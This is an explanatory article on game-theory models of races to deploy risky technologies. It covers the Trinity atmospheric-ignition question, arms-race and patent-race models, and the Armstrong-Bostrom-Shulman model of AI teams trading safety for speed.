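# Deploying a risky technology now or waiting to make it safer: models of races in which knowledge grows

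## The choice between deploying now and waiting

Some technologies are dangerous mainly because people use them before they understand them. Whoever holds such a technology can build and deploy a version now, at today's level of risk, or wait, study it and deploy a safer version later. If a rival is working on the same technology, waiting may mean losing to them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models this choice as a race in which knowledge grows. The players may be states or firms, and the technology may be a weapon, a medicine or an AI system.

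The best-known case is the first atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build one. Edward Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth, and asked whether it might start a fusion reaction (light nuclei joining and releasing energy) in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. Such a reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's later recollection that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men nonetheless agreed to continue developing the bomb and to work out the size of the danger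 as they went.

Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, quickly found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan prints in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski later did a more careful calculation at Los Alamos. Fusing nitrogen would heat the air, but hot electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent to that radiation. The team exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945. In a report the following year, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin found that the energy losses exceed the gains at every temperature. Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) argue in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the data of the time could not rule out ignition, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The popular story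 that Compton accepted a risk of up to three in a million comes from an unreliable magazine article, and Bethe denied that any such figure existed.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) opens with this episode before building a model of waiting to learn, and attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. That fear explains the project better than it explains the test. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of the fear to mid-1942. In June of that year Compton warned that the Germans, if they knew what the Americans knew, should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, though he had no intelligence about German work. At about the same time the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and stopped giving it priority. By the end of 1943 British intelligence thought the German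 programme was going nowhere, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, would not accept that as final. By November 1944 the scientific head of the mission that searched captured German laboratories had concluded that there was no German bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. So a mostly mistaken belief about a rival sped up the work, but the work continued after the belief had gone, and Wellerstein notes that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left.

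Nobody can undo a deployment that ends in disaster. More study lowers the risk, or at least shows how large it is, so postponing has a value that economists call the option value of waiting. But a rival may act in the meantime, and its action can do harm in more than one way. Ord observes, for example, that if Teller had been right about an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, a secret German programme could have ignited it too.

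### How long to wait without a rival

Take the rival away first. Let p(t) be the probability that deployment at time t causes a disaster, and suppose that research shrinks it at a steady rate s:

p(t) = p₀ · exp(−st)

Here p₀ is the risk of deploying today. With s = 0.10 a year, research removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

Waiting costs something too, or nobody would ever deploy. A convenient way to write the cost is as a hazard rate: the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that none has happened yet. Think of a town that needs a new dam and faces a 2% chance each year of a flood that would destroy it. Its hazard rate is c = 0.02, and its chance of getting through t years is exp(−ct), which is about 82% for ten years. The decision-maker wants to get through the wait and then deploy without disaster, so the quantity to maximise is

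V(t) = exp(−ct) · (1 − p(t))

Differentiating gives

V′(t) = exp(−ct) · [s·p(t) − c·(1 − p(t))]

The term s·p(t) is the risk that a little more research removes. The term c·(1 − p(t)) is what a little more waiting costs: the hazard c, multiplied by the chance that deployment would have gone well. While the risk is high, research removes more than the delay costs, and waiting pays. As p(t) falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows, so the bracket changes sign only once. The best moment to deploy comes when s·p = c·(1 − p), that is, when the risk has fallen to

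p\* = c / (s + c)

With p₀ = 0.5, s = 0.10 and c = 0.02, the first year of research lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while the delay lowers the chance of a good outcome by about one, so the decision-maker waits. The risk falls to the stopping risk of 0.02/0.12, or about 17%, after ln(0.5/0.167)/0.10 ≈ 11 years. Deploying then gives a 67% overall chance of a good outcome, compared with 50% for deploying at once and 62% for waiting twenty years.

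The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the rule. If the technology starts at a risk of 90% instead of 50%, the decision-maker waits about 17 years instead of 11, but still deploys when the risk reaches 17%. If the risk starts below 17%, there is no reason to wait. Both the length of the wait and the risk at deployment depend heavily on the two rates. If the rate of loss from waiting doubles to 0.04, the decision-maker deploys after less than six years at a risk of 29%. If instead research goes twice as fast, the decision-maker deploys after eight and a half years at a risk of 9%, so in this example faster learning makes deployment both earlier and safer.

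The final risk is as high as one in six because the formula treats a disaster during the wait as exactly as bad as a disaster at deployment. That may be about right for the town and its dam. But if a technology could harm everyone while delay harms only some people, following the formula would mean deploying too early.

A player with a rival also risks losing the race. If it plans to wait eleven years, the rival may deploy in the fifth. The rival may also cause the disaster, however cautious the player is.

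### Tools for analysing a race

A rival's timing depends on what it expects the first player to do, and the first player's timing depends on the rival's, so a model has to solve for both choices together. Including the rival in c, as one more hazard of waiting, would work if rivals acted at a fixed rate, like floods.

A *game* is a situation of this kind, and a *payoff* is a number for how much a player values a result. In his remark about the Nazis, for instance, Compton gave a shared disaster a lower payoff than defeat. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two firms have developed the same drug. Each can release it now or test it for another year, after which it is safe. A firm that sells alone earns 10, two firms that share the market earn 5 each, and a firm shut out of the market earns 0. An accident with either firm's untested drug ruins both firms, and each gets −10. A firm's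 average payoffs depend on how likely an untested drug is to cause an accident.

| What the firms do | Payoff if the accident risk is 20% | Payoff if the accident risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test for a year | 5 | 5 |
| This firm releases now, the rival tests | 6 | 4 |
| This firm tests, the rival releases now | −2 | −3 |
| Both release now | −0.4 | −2.65 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. At a risk of 20%, the only equilibrium is for both firms to release immediately. Each firm does better by releasing, whether its rival tests (6 instead of 5) or releases (−0.4 instead of −2). Both therefore get −0.4, although each would get 5 if both tested.

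At 30%, however, a firm that trusts its rival to test prefers to test as well, since testing gives it 5 and releasing gives it 4. Both firms testing is now an equilibrium. Both releasing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to release gets −2.65 from releasing and −3 from testing. A firm releases if it thinks the probability that its rival will release is above about 74%. This is *preemption*, acting early because a rival might act first. Compton argued this way in his 1942 memo, using a guess about German progress in place of the probability.

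A state can also have a less selfish motive for deploying first, which is to prevent a riskier deployment by a rival. If it could deploy today at a 10% risk of disaster and expected a rival to try tomorrow at 40%, it might go ahead because winning would remove the rival's reason to try. Stafford and colleagues include this among the incentives in races where everyone shares the risk.

Real races last longer than one move. A *state variable* is a quantity that carries over from one period to the next and affects what the players can do, such as the number of trials each drug firm has completed. A game has an *infinite horizon* if it has no fixed last period. Suppose a regulator will accept the drug only until the end of year three. Both firms know that waiting is worthless in that year, and this affects what they do in year two. Without the deadline, they could always wait.

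Longer games need a stricter idea of equilibrium because players can make threats. Suppose one firm threatens to release its untested drug if its rival opens a second laboratory. If releasing the drug would hurt the firm more than it helped once the laboratory was open, the rival should ignore the threat. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs. It is a set of strategies, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, such that no player can gain by changing strategy after any history of play. Credible promises are still possible. For example, two firms might each test thoroughly as long as the other always has, and cut trials short permanently after the first breach, provided each would want to do so when the time came.

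A *Markov-perfect equilibrium* is narrower. Strategies may depend only on the current state, and no player can gain by changing strategy in any state. If the state is the number of completed trials, a firm cannot punish a shortcut that its rival took two years ago unless the shortcut changed that number. Stafford and colleagues consider only equilibria of this type because they want to see how material conditions, such as costs and probabilities, affect the danger. This restriction excludes cooperation sustained by the threat of retaliation, however well it might work in practice.

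### Safety learned by waiting and safety learned by use

The stopping rule is based on the assumption that the risk falls over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption about where safety knowledge comes from fits some dangers much better than others.

Research could mostly settle the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe and Konopinski did their calculations on paper. The missing measurements required an accelerator, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory built in the early 1950s, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his co-workers had assumed. Physicists could in principle have learned this before exploding any bomb. Bigger bombs, up to the 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961, then confirmed that the air would not ignite, but testing this with explosions risked causing the disaster that physicists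 had feared.

The prediction for the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 was wrong. Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would add nothing. It added more energy than the form they were counting on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. Ord points out that they had spent much longer on this calculation than on Teller's question, and knew more about fusion by then. More desk work might have caught the mistake, but they learned of it only from the explosion.

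If safety comes mainly from use, waiting as the stopping rule defines it achieves little, because the risk stays the same while the cost c continues to accrue. People who favour early deployment often argue this way, but the argument holds only if the lessons of early use carry over to what comes later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes that condition explicit in a model of firms deciding when to adopt AI. The firms learn about productivity, not safety, but the same logic applies. The value of a unit of learning from full deployment is proportional to m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀), where m₀ is the performance of today's AI model, μ the expected performance of a later one, and ρ the degree to which the learning transfers. If ρ is near zero, the firm has learned how to run a system that it is about to replace. A firm can learn more, with far less commitment, from a pilot designed around portable tests,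 although those lessons have value only if it goes on to invest.

In an intermediate case, research can produce the needed safety knowledge, but only by studying a more advanced version of the technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI development this way. The hazard at any moment is h(F)·exp(−S), where F is the level of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If developers hold capability constant and research yields a constant flow of knowledge, S grows linearly and the hazard falls exponentially, just as p(t) does in the stopping rule. But stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained on weak models may lose its value as capability advances. If the yield is constant and knowledge transfers fully, it is best to pause for research early. Pausing later is better only if stronger models make research more productive and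 early knowledge would have lost value. Even then, the added protection has to outweigh both the protection given up in the meantime and the greater hazard of pausing with a more capable system.

Competition affects all of these ways of learning because each takes time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models competition by subtracting one fixed cost of late entry from the value of waiting and another from the value of piloting, which makes immediate deployment more attractive. This approach, which again folds competition into c, captures the pressure on a single firm but leaves out the possibility that the rival, seeing the same risks, would also rather wait.

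## Classic models of arms races and patent races

Models of arms races, and later of patent races, gradually came to include the rival's own choices. They differ in what carries over from one period to the next, how far ahead the players look, and what the race wastes.

### Arms races

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model, which Smith (2020) reviews in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, follows the arms of two countries, x and y:

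dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) models two countries, each of which arms faster the more arms the other has, and more slowly the more it has already. He calls k and l, which set how strongly each country responds to the other's arms, "defence coefficients". The terms in a and b slow each country's arming and represent objections to the cost, while g and h represent hostile or friendly feelings about the treaty situation.

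Whether such a race settles down depends on the product of the two countries' reactions. If the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the second country's arms settle l/b higher. The first country then adds k/a units for each of those, so a full round multiplies the original unit by kl/(ab). The rounds shrink and the race is stable if ab > kl, but the rounds grow if ab < kl.

Two identical countries with a = b = 2 and g = h = 10 each end up with g/(a − k) units, so raising suspicion from k = 1 to k = 1.8 increases each country's final stock from 10 units to 50. At k = 2 there is no resting point, and the stocks grow without limit. Once k exceeds a, the outcome depends on the starting stocks and on the countries' feelings toward each other, g and h. With k = 3 and friendly feelings of g = h = −10, the countries arm forever if each starts with more than 10 units and disarm if each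 starts with less than 10.

In Richardson's model, stocks carry over, but nobody makes a decision. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries never look ahead, so they have no horizon. They also have no payoffs, so the model contains no measure of loss. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could end in war, though Smith remarks that it could in principle end in bankruptcy.

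Richardson took the exponential growth of the two alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model. That is weak evidence, because military spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith finds little evidence of stable equations of this kind in later data. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model between 1962 and 1997, but stopped fitting it at about the time both became nuclear powers.

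Game theorists let the countries choose whether to arm, using the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that the two drug firms play when the accident risk is 20%. Suppose a state gets 3 a year if neither side arms, 1 if both do, 4 if it arms alone and 0 if only its rival arms. Each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, so both arm and get 1 instead of 3, the difference being their spending on weapons that cancel out.

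If the game repeats every year with no final year, the states can do better by promising, as the drug firms could, to cooperate until one of them breaches and never again after that. A state that breaches gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so the promise holds if each state values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. With a known final year, both would arm in that year whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the year before it, and by the same reasoning they would arm in every earlier year. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) belong to this tradition, in which a cooperative equilibrium represents an arms-control agreement.

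Only the memory of past behaviour carries over from one year to the next in this game, so in a Markov-perfect equilibrium both sides would arm every year. Retaliation also requires the victim of a breach to survive, and a state with no weapons may not. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, point out that long-lasting disarmed peace has been rare, although states deal with one another repeatedly.

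Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, added the option of attack. Two states divide their income between consumption and arms in each of infinitely many periods, and either may attack. Powell gives conditions under which neither attacks, and finds the peaceful Markov-perfect equilibrium that is best for both. The loss is the consumption that each state gives up to deter the other.

That result depends on the order of moves. Powell's states take turns, so each sets its arms knowing that the other will respond before it can adjust. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) have two countries choose arms simultaneously, see each other's choices and then decide whether to fight. Permanent peace is then almost impossible unless war is extremely costly. If both countries always held matching forces, one could save money by trimming its own slightly,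 because war would still cost its rival too much to be worth starting. When the cost of war is moderate, both countries therefore choose at random among three types of arms level. Doves arm so lightly that they are sometimes attacked. Deterrents arm enough to hold off a strong opponent, which is more than they would need against a weak one. Hawks arm heavily enough to attack. War eventually breaks out at a random date, so the countries suffer destruction as well as spending on arms. More effective arms make war less likely in any one period, because the two countries' forces more often offset each other, but they may raise spending enough to leave the countries worse off.

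In both models, arms last only for the period in which a state pays for them. Fearon (2011) compares this to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year in *Arming and Arms Races*. Fearon wanted a model in which states choose how much to arm, arms accumulate, and either side can attack at any time, but found none in the literature.

In the simplest version of Fearon's own model, each state decides in every period whether to build one more unit, sees what the other did, and then decides whether to attack. Units never wear out, and there is no last period. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender, and the winner takes over the loser. When both hold a units, the danger is that one builds another while the other does not. The attack fails if a + 1 < ma, that is, if

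a > 1/(m − 1)

If two states value conquest and the future enough, they build weapons at the same pace until each has the first whole number of units above this limit, and then stop. If attackers need three times the defender's force, each state stops at one unit. If attackers need 1.5 times the defender's force, each stops at three, and if they need only 1.1 times, at eleven. Neither state ever uses these weapons, and both would be better off if they could commit to having none.

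Small leads matter most at the start, because one unit is a large share of a small arsenal. With m = 1.5, a state that has two units against one will very probably fight and win, but if it has three against two, the other will very probably catch up and both will stop.

Fearon then makes the outcome of a war uncertain. Suppose one unit of arms costs half a period's income, conquest would raise a state's income by 80%, and a state values each period 10% less than the one before. If the odds of victory equal the ratio of the two forces, three units each are enough for peace. If the odds equal the square of that ratio, which makes a small advantage matter more, each state would need six. Completing that build-up would cost each state about 20% of its income, averaged over time, while its expected loss from fighting now at even odds is 10%. The states therefore fight in the first period to avoid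 an expensive race, even though that race would have ended in peace.

If one state wants conquest and the other only security, Fearon finds that the peaceful state holds at least as many arms as the other whenever the race ends without war. The peaceful state needs them for deterrence, while the other has no reason to pay for an army it will not be able to use. In a later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms also give states influence over disputed issues short of war. States can then limit their competition, but only as far as the danger of attack allows.

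The arms stocks in Fearon's model come closest to knowledge that builds up over time, but they are certain to grow whenever a state pays for more arms, and adding arms never makes the existing ones safer. The only benefit a state gets from not building is the money it saves.

### Patent races without memory

A firm in a patent race harms its rival by finishing first. In the simplest model, chance decides who does. Suppose firm 1 makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate h₁ and firm 2 at h₂, independently of each other. The probability that neither has succeeded by time t is exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t). Firm 1 wins in the next short interval dt if nobody has won yet and its own research then succeeds, which has probability h₁·exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)·dt. Adding this up over all times gives

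P(firm 1 wins) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)

The expected wait until one of the firms succeeds is 1/(h₁ + h₂). If h₁ is 0.2 a year and h₂ is 0.1, firm 1 wins two times out of three, and the discovery takes a little over three years on average.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, asked how much research firms would choose to buy in such a race. Let V be the value of the patent on the day of discovery and r the interest rate. A firm pays c(h₁) at the start for a discovery rate of h₁, and expects

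h₁·V / (r + h₁ + h₂) − c(h₁)

A slightly higher h₁ raises the first term at the rate (r + h₂)·V / (r + h₁ + h₂)² and lowers firm 2's expected prize at the rate h₂·V / (r + h₁ + h₂)². The two firms together therefore gain only r·V / (r + h₁ + h₂)², which is the value of getting the discovery sooner. The rest of firm 1's gain is a transfer from firm 2, which firm 1 does not count as a cost. If r = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.2, this transfer makes up two thirds of firm 1's marginal benefit from spending more.

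With V = 100 and a price of 12 for each 0.1 of discovery rate, both firms choose a rate of 0.2. Each spends 24 for an expected prize of 40, an expected profit of 16. If they could agree on their spending, each would spend about 11 and expect a profit of about 21. The race shortens the average time to discovery from a little over five years to two and a half, but the extra speed costs the two firms more than it is worth to them. Loury also found that if small laboratories are inefficient, too many firms enter, because firms keep entering until none expects a profit.

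These conclusions assume that the prize equals the benefit to society. If a new drug is worth much more to patients than to the firm that sells it, rival firms may spend less than would be best for patients, even when they spend more than is best for themselves.

The effect of rivalry also depends on when firms pay. In Loury's model, each firm pays everything at the start and spends less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to recover the money. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) have firms pay continuously until one wins, and find that each spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals. For this version without fixed costs, Vickers (1985) shows in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that a firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals V minus the expected value of staying in the race. More rivals lower the value of staying in the race, so a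 firm gains more from winning now. The race also tends to end sooner, so a firm's total expected spending may fall even as its rate of spending rises.

In either version, if nobody succeeds this year, the firms face exactly the same race next year, so they cannot learn by waiting or fall behind. Vickers shows that even if firms can plan their effort over time, they choose the same effort throughout, provided there is no final date and they discount the prize in the same way as the costs. Vickers adds that these are not properly models of races, because past efforts matter in a race.

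### Races in which firms see who is ahead

When past effort improves a firm's chance of discovery, a tiny head start can decide the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose hazard rates rise with experience, one of which starts slightly earlier. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both stayed in until the discovery, both would lose money.

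The reasoning works backwards from a later point in the race. Once a firm has enough experience, it can expect a profit from then on, even against an active rival. The firm that started first reaches this point first, and its rival can then be sure that the leader will never leave. The rival would be losing money and would have to quit. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the second firm never starts. A head start of one day is enough to keep it out, even though it might have won almost half the time had it stayed. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower competes only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

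The firm with less experience can hope to overtake its rival if the research has stages. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable product. The less experienced firm may be lucky and make the preliminary invention first. It is then ahead, perhaps by so much that its rival gives up. This possibility can keep both firms in the first stage, even though both know that it may later be worthwhile for only one of them to continue.

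A firm can also leap ahead by working unobserved. In another version of the model, research involves no luck, but each firm learns what the other did only after the period ends. A firm can advance one step at a low cost or two at a high cost, and whoever reaches the finish first wins. If both reach it in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides an exact tie. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30.

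If the leader has one step left and the follower two, both randomize in equilibrium. If the leader were sure to take one cheap step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader were sure to take two, the follower would drop out, and the leader would have wasted money. The leader takes the cheap step with probability 0.6, so the follower's expected winnings from taking two steps equal their cost (0.6 × 50 = 30). The follower stays in with probability 0.4, which makes the leader's two options equally good. The follower wins 12% of the time and gains nothing on average, while the leader expects to gain 70. Had they been level with one step left, both would have taken two steps and expected to gain only 20.

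A follower two or more steps behind drops out immediately, and the leader finishes at the cheaper research speed. This holds even if the patent is more valuable, although firms that are close together then compete for longer and leaps are more likely. The waste therefore occurs while the firms are level or nearly level. If they start level in a long race, they do a burst of research until one quits, which on average uses up the profit the winner will make. The sooner each firm sees the other's progress, the less chance the follower has of catching up. In the limit, where they see it immediately, the firms compete only when they are exactly level.

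Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also removed luck, and let each player respond to the other's moves. Suppose players take turns and can afford at most two steps per turn. A player who starts its turn two steps from the finish wins at once. If its opponent moves first but is three steps away, the opponent cannot prevent this. The opponent should therefore spend nothing, and the winner can finish as if it were alone in the race. Harris and Vickers found that the winner often acts as if it were alone from the start, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

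Vickers's thesis includes a variant in which one player wants only to keep the other from getting the prize. This motive gives that player an advantage because it makes its threat to stay in the race more believable. A monopolist defending its market might be in this position, as might a state that mainly fears what its enemy would do with a new weapon.

When luck again affects the race, a player who falls behind need not give up entirely. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let both players choose how hard to work at each point, with chance deciding when their work succeeds. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers had earlier studied such a race as a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. In that race, both players keep trying until the end, but their efforts fall sharply once one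 of them leads, and the leader very probably wins.

Progress carries over in all these races, and the players observe it at once or after a delay. A player that has fallen behind can only work harder, slow down or leave, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues it can also cut corners on safety.

### Choosing when to move

In some races, the technology already exists and the competitors choose when to use it. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) consider two firms that can each adopt a new technology once. The cost of adopting it falls over time, but the first firm to adopt earns more until the other follows.

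An invented example shows how the threat of preemption works. Adopting a technology costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by 10% a year. The interest rate is also 10%. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, $10 million a year while it is the only adopter, and $4 million a year once both firms have adopted. Postponing adoption by a year saves about 20% of the cost, half from the falling price and half from interest. A firm that cannot be first therefore waits until 20% of the cost has fallen to the $4 million a year it would earn, which happens after about sixteen years, when the cost is $20 million. A firm certain to go first would wait only until 20% of the cost had fallen to $10 million, which happens after about seven years, when the cost is $50 million.

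It has no such certainty. The firm in second place expects much less than the leader, so it would rather adopt just before year seven and take the lead. Its rival would then do better to adopt slightly earlier. The incentive to undercut disappears only when being first is worth no more than being second.

| Adopter | Year | Cost at adoption | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, if the other must let it go first | 6.9 | 50 | 13 |
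| First firm, if either may go first | 2.2 | 80 | 4 |
| Second firm, in both cases | 16.1 | 20 | 4 |

Preemption uses up the whole advantage of moving first, a result Fudenberg and Tirole call rent equalisation. The first firm still earns 10 a year for almost fourteen years, but it has paid so much to adopt early that it is no better off than the second. The loss comes entirely from adopting too early, since the firms buy the same technology as before. Fudenberg and Tirole prove the result for two firms and show that it does not hold in general for three or more.

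They also find that both firms may wait if adopting first gains them little. In a modified version of the example, each firm already earns 6 a year from an older product. A firm that adopts alone earns 8 and pushes the other down to 3, and once both have adopted, each earns 7. Together the firms gain little from the new technology, so they would like to adopt it at the same time, after thirty years, when the cost has fallen to 5. Waiting until then is worth about 60.3 to each. Neither gains by adopting earlier, because before year sixteen adoption costs too much, and after that the other firm would follow at once.

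But preemption is also an equilibrium here. If each firm expects the other to rush, one of them adopts in year twelve, and both end up with 55. The outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as it does for the two drug firms facing a 30% risk of an accident.

The firms in these examples know exactly how costs and profits will develop. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds instead had the value of the patent, V, move up and down at random. Each of two firms can pay a one-off cost K to open a laboratory, which then makes the discovery at a constant rate h, as in the memoryless race. Waiting has an option value because a firm can see whether V rises before spending K, which it cannot get back.

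If V has no upward or downward trend, a firm alone breaks even when V = K·(r + h)/h. It does not invest at that point, because V might fall. It waits until V is m times as high, where m grows with the volatility of V. Two firms that both wait and then invest together need a higher value, because each is less likely to win:

V (one firm alone) = m·K·(r + h)/h

V (two firms together) = m·K·(r + 2h)/h

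Whether rivals can wait this long depends on how much one would gain by starting first. At an interest rate of 4%, a discovery rate of 8% a year and a volatility of 20% a year, m is 2. A lone firm would break even at a patent value of 1.5 times K and invest at 3 times K. With a rival, fear of preemption leads the first firm to invest at about 1.7 times K, so competition destroys nearly all the value of waiting.

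With a discovery rate of 2% and a volatility of 50%, m is almost 5, and the outcome can reverse. A lone firm would invest when the patent is worth about 15 times K, but two rivals can both hold back until it is worth almost 20 times K. Because research is slow, the first firm to invest is unlikely to succeed before the second joins in. It also gives up the chance to wait, which is valuable when the patent's value varies so much. Weeds found that rivals in this position wait longer than they would if they cooperated, because each fears that opening a laboratory would start a race.

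Fudenberg and Tirole had already shown that rivals can hold back together without uncertainty, but uncertainty gives them another reason to. In Weeds's model, the firms wait for news about the value of the patent. Both firms get this news at the same time and for free, and waiting for it makes neither better at research.

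## Races with a shared disaster and a single choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that teams can win by skimping on precautions, and in which a careless winner causes a disaster that harms everyone. In a patent race, by contrast, the loser loses money but the prize itself is harmless. The paper is about teams building the first very powerful AI, but the same mathematics fits other dangerous technologies.

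Each team has a random capability c, with all values from 0 to μ equally likely. The team then chooses a fixed safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes the disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward the rival. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues later also measured enmity relative to a shared disaster. The spread of capabilities, μ, determines how much a team can gain by taking fewer precautions. A team that drops all its precautions can make up the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a quarter of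 that gap if μ is 4.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would give it slightly less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)·s. The laggard therefore leaves the leader alone if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, that is, if s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

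With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader cannot keep its safety level at 0.5. The laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.1 from losing. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The laggard chooses 0.05, which makes their scores equal. The leader wins ties, but would lose if it took any more care. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and both would get four times as much. But the laggard has no reason to keep to such an agreement, because it could then win by lowering its safety level by slightly more than 0.2.

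Small leads are more common than large ones when chance draws both capabilities. Averaging the risk 1 − Δ/e over all possible leads gives

Risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ ≥ e

Risk = 1 − μ/(3e) if μ < e

Enmity and spread affect the risk only through their ratio. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 67%. Halving the enmity or doubling the spread lowers it to 42%. The technology largely determines the spread, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, for instance through joint projects.

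Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show how firms could lower it by contract. If every firm promises to give away a share τ of its winnings, losing costs less compared with winning. Enmity falls in effect to

e·(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d is how bad the firms find the donations on the same scale as e. If firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half their winnings to causes with d = 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk from 67% to 49%. The promise has to survive victory, however, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

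### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity e | Spread μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
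| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time, so cutting its safety by a small amount z lowers its expected payoff by z/2. The cut raises its chance of winning by only z/μ, which is worth little if μ is large.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak. A weak team can win only against another weak team, and the probability that both are weak falls as 1/μ². When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, whose probability falls only as 1/μ. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private when the spread of capabilities is wide, but it can be safer when enmity and spread are both low.

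Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When capabilities are public and e = μ = 1, the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. The exception is a race in which capabilities are secret and vary widely, because extra teams then make a weak winner less likely.

In all these cases the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, then

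P(state 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

They call m the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.2 in the final score wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues give 1939 and 1940 as an example of low decisiveness. Estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb then ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results on fission.

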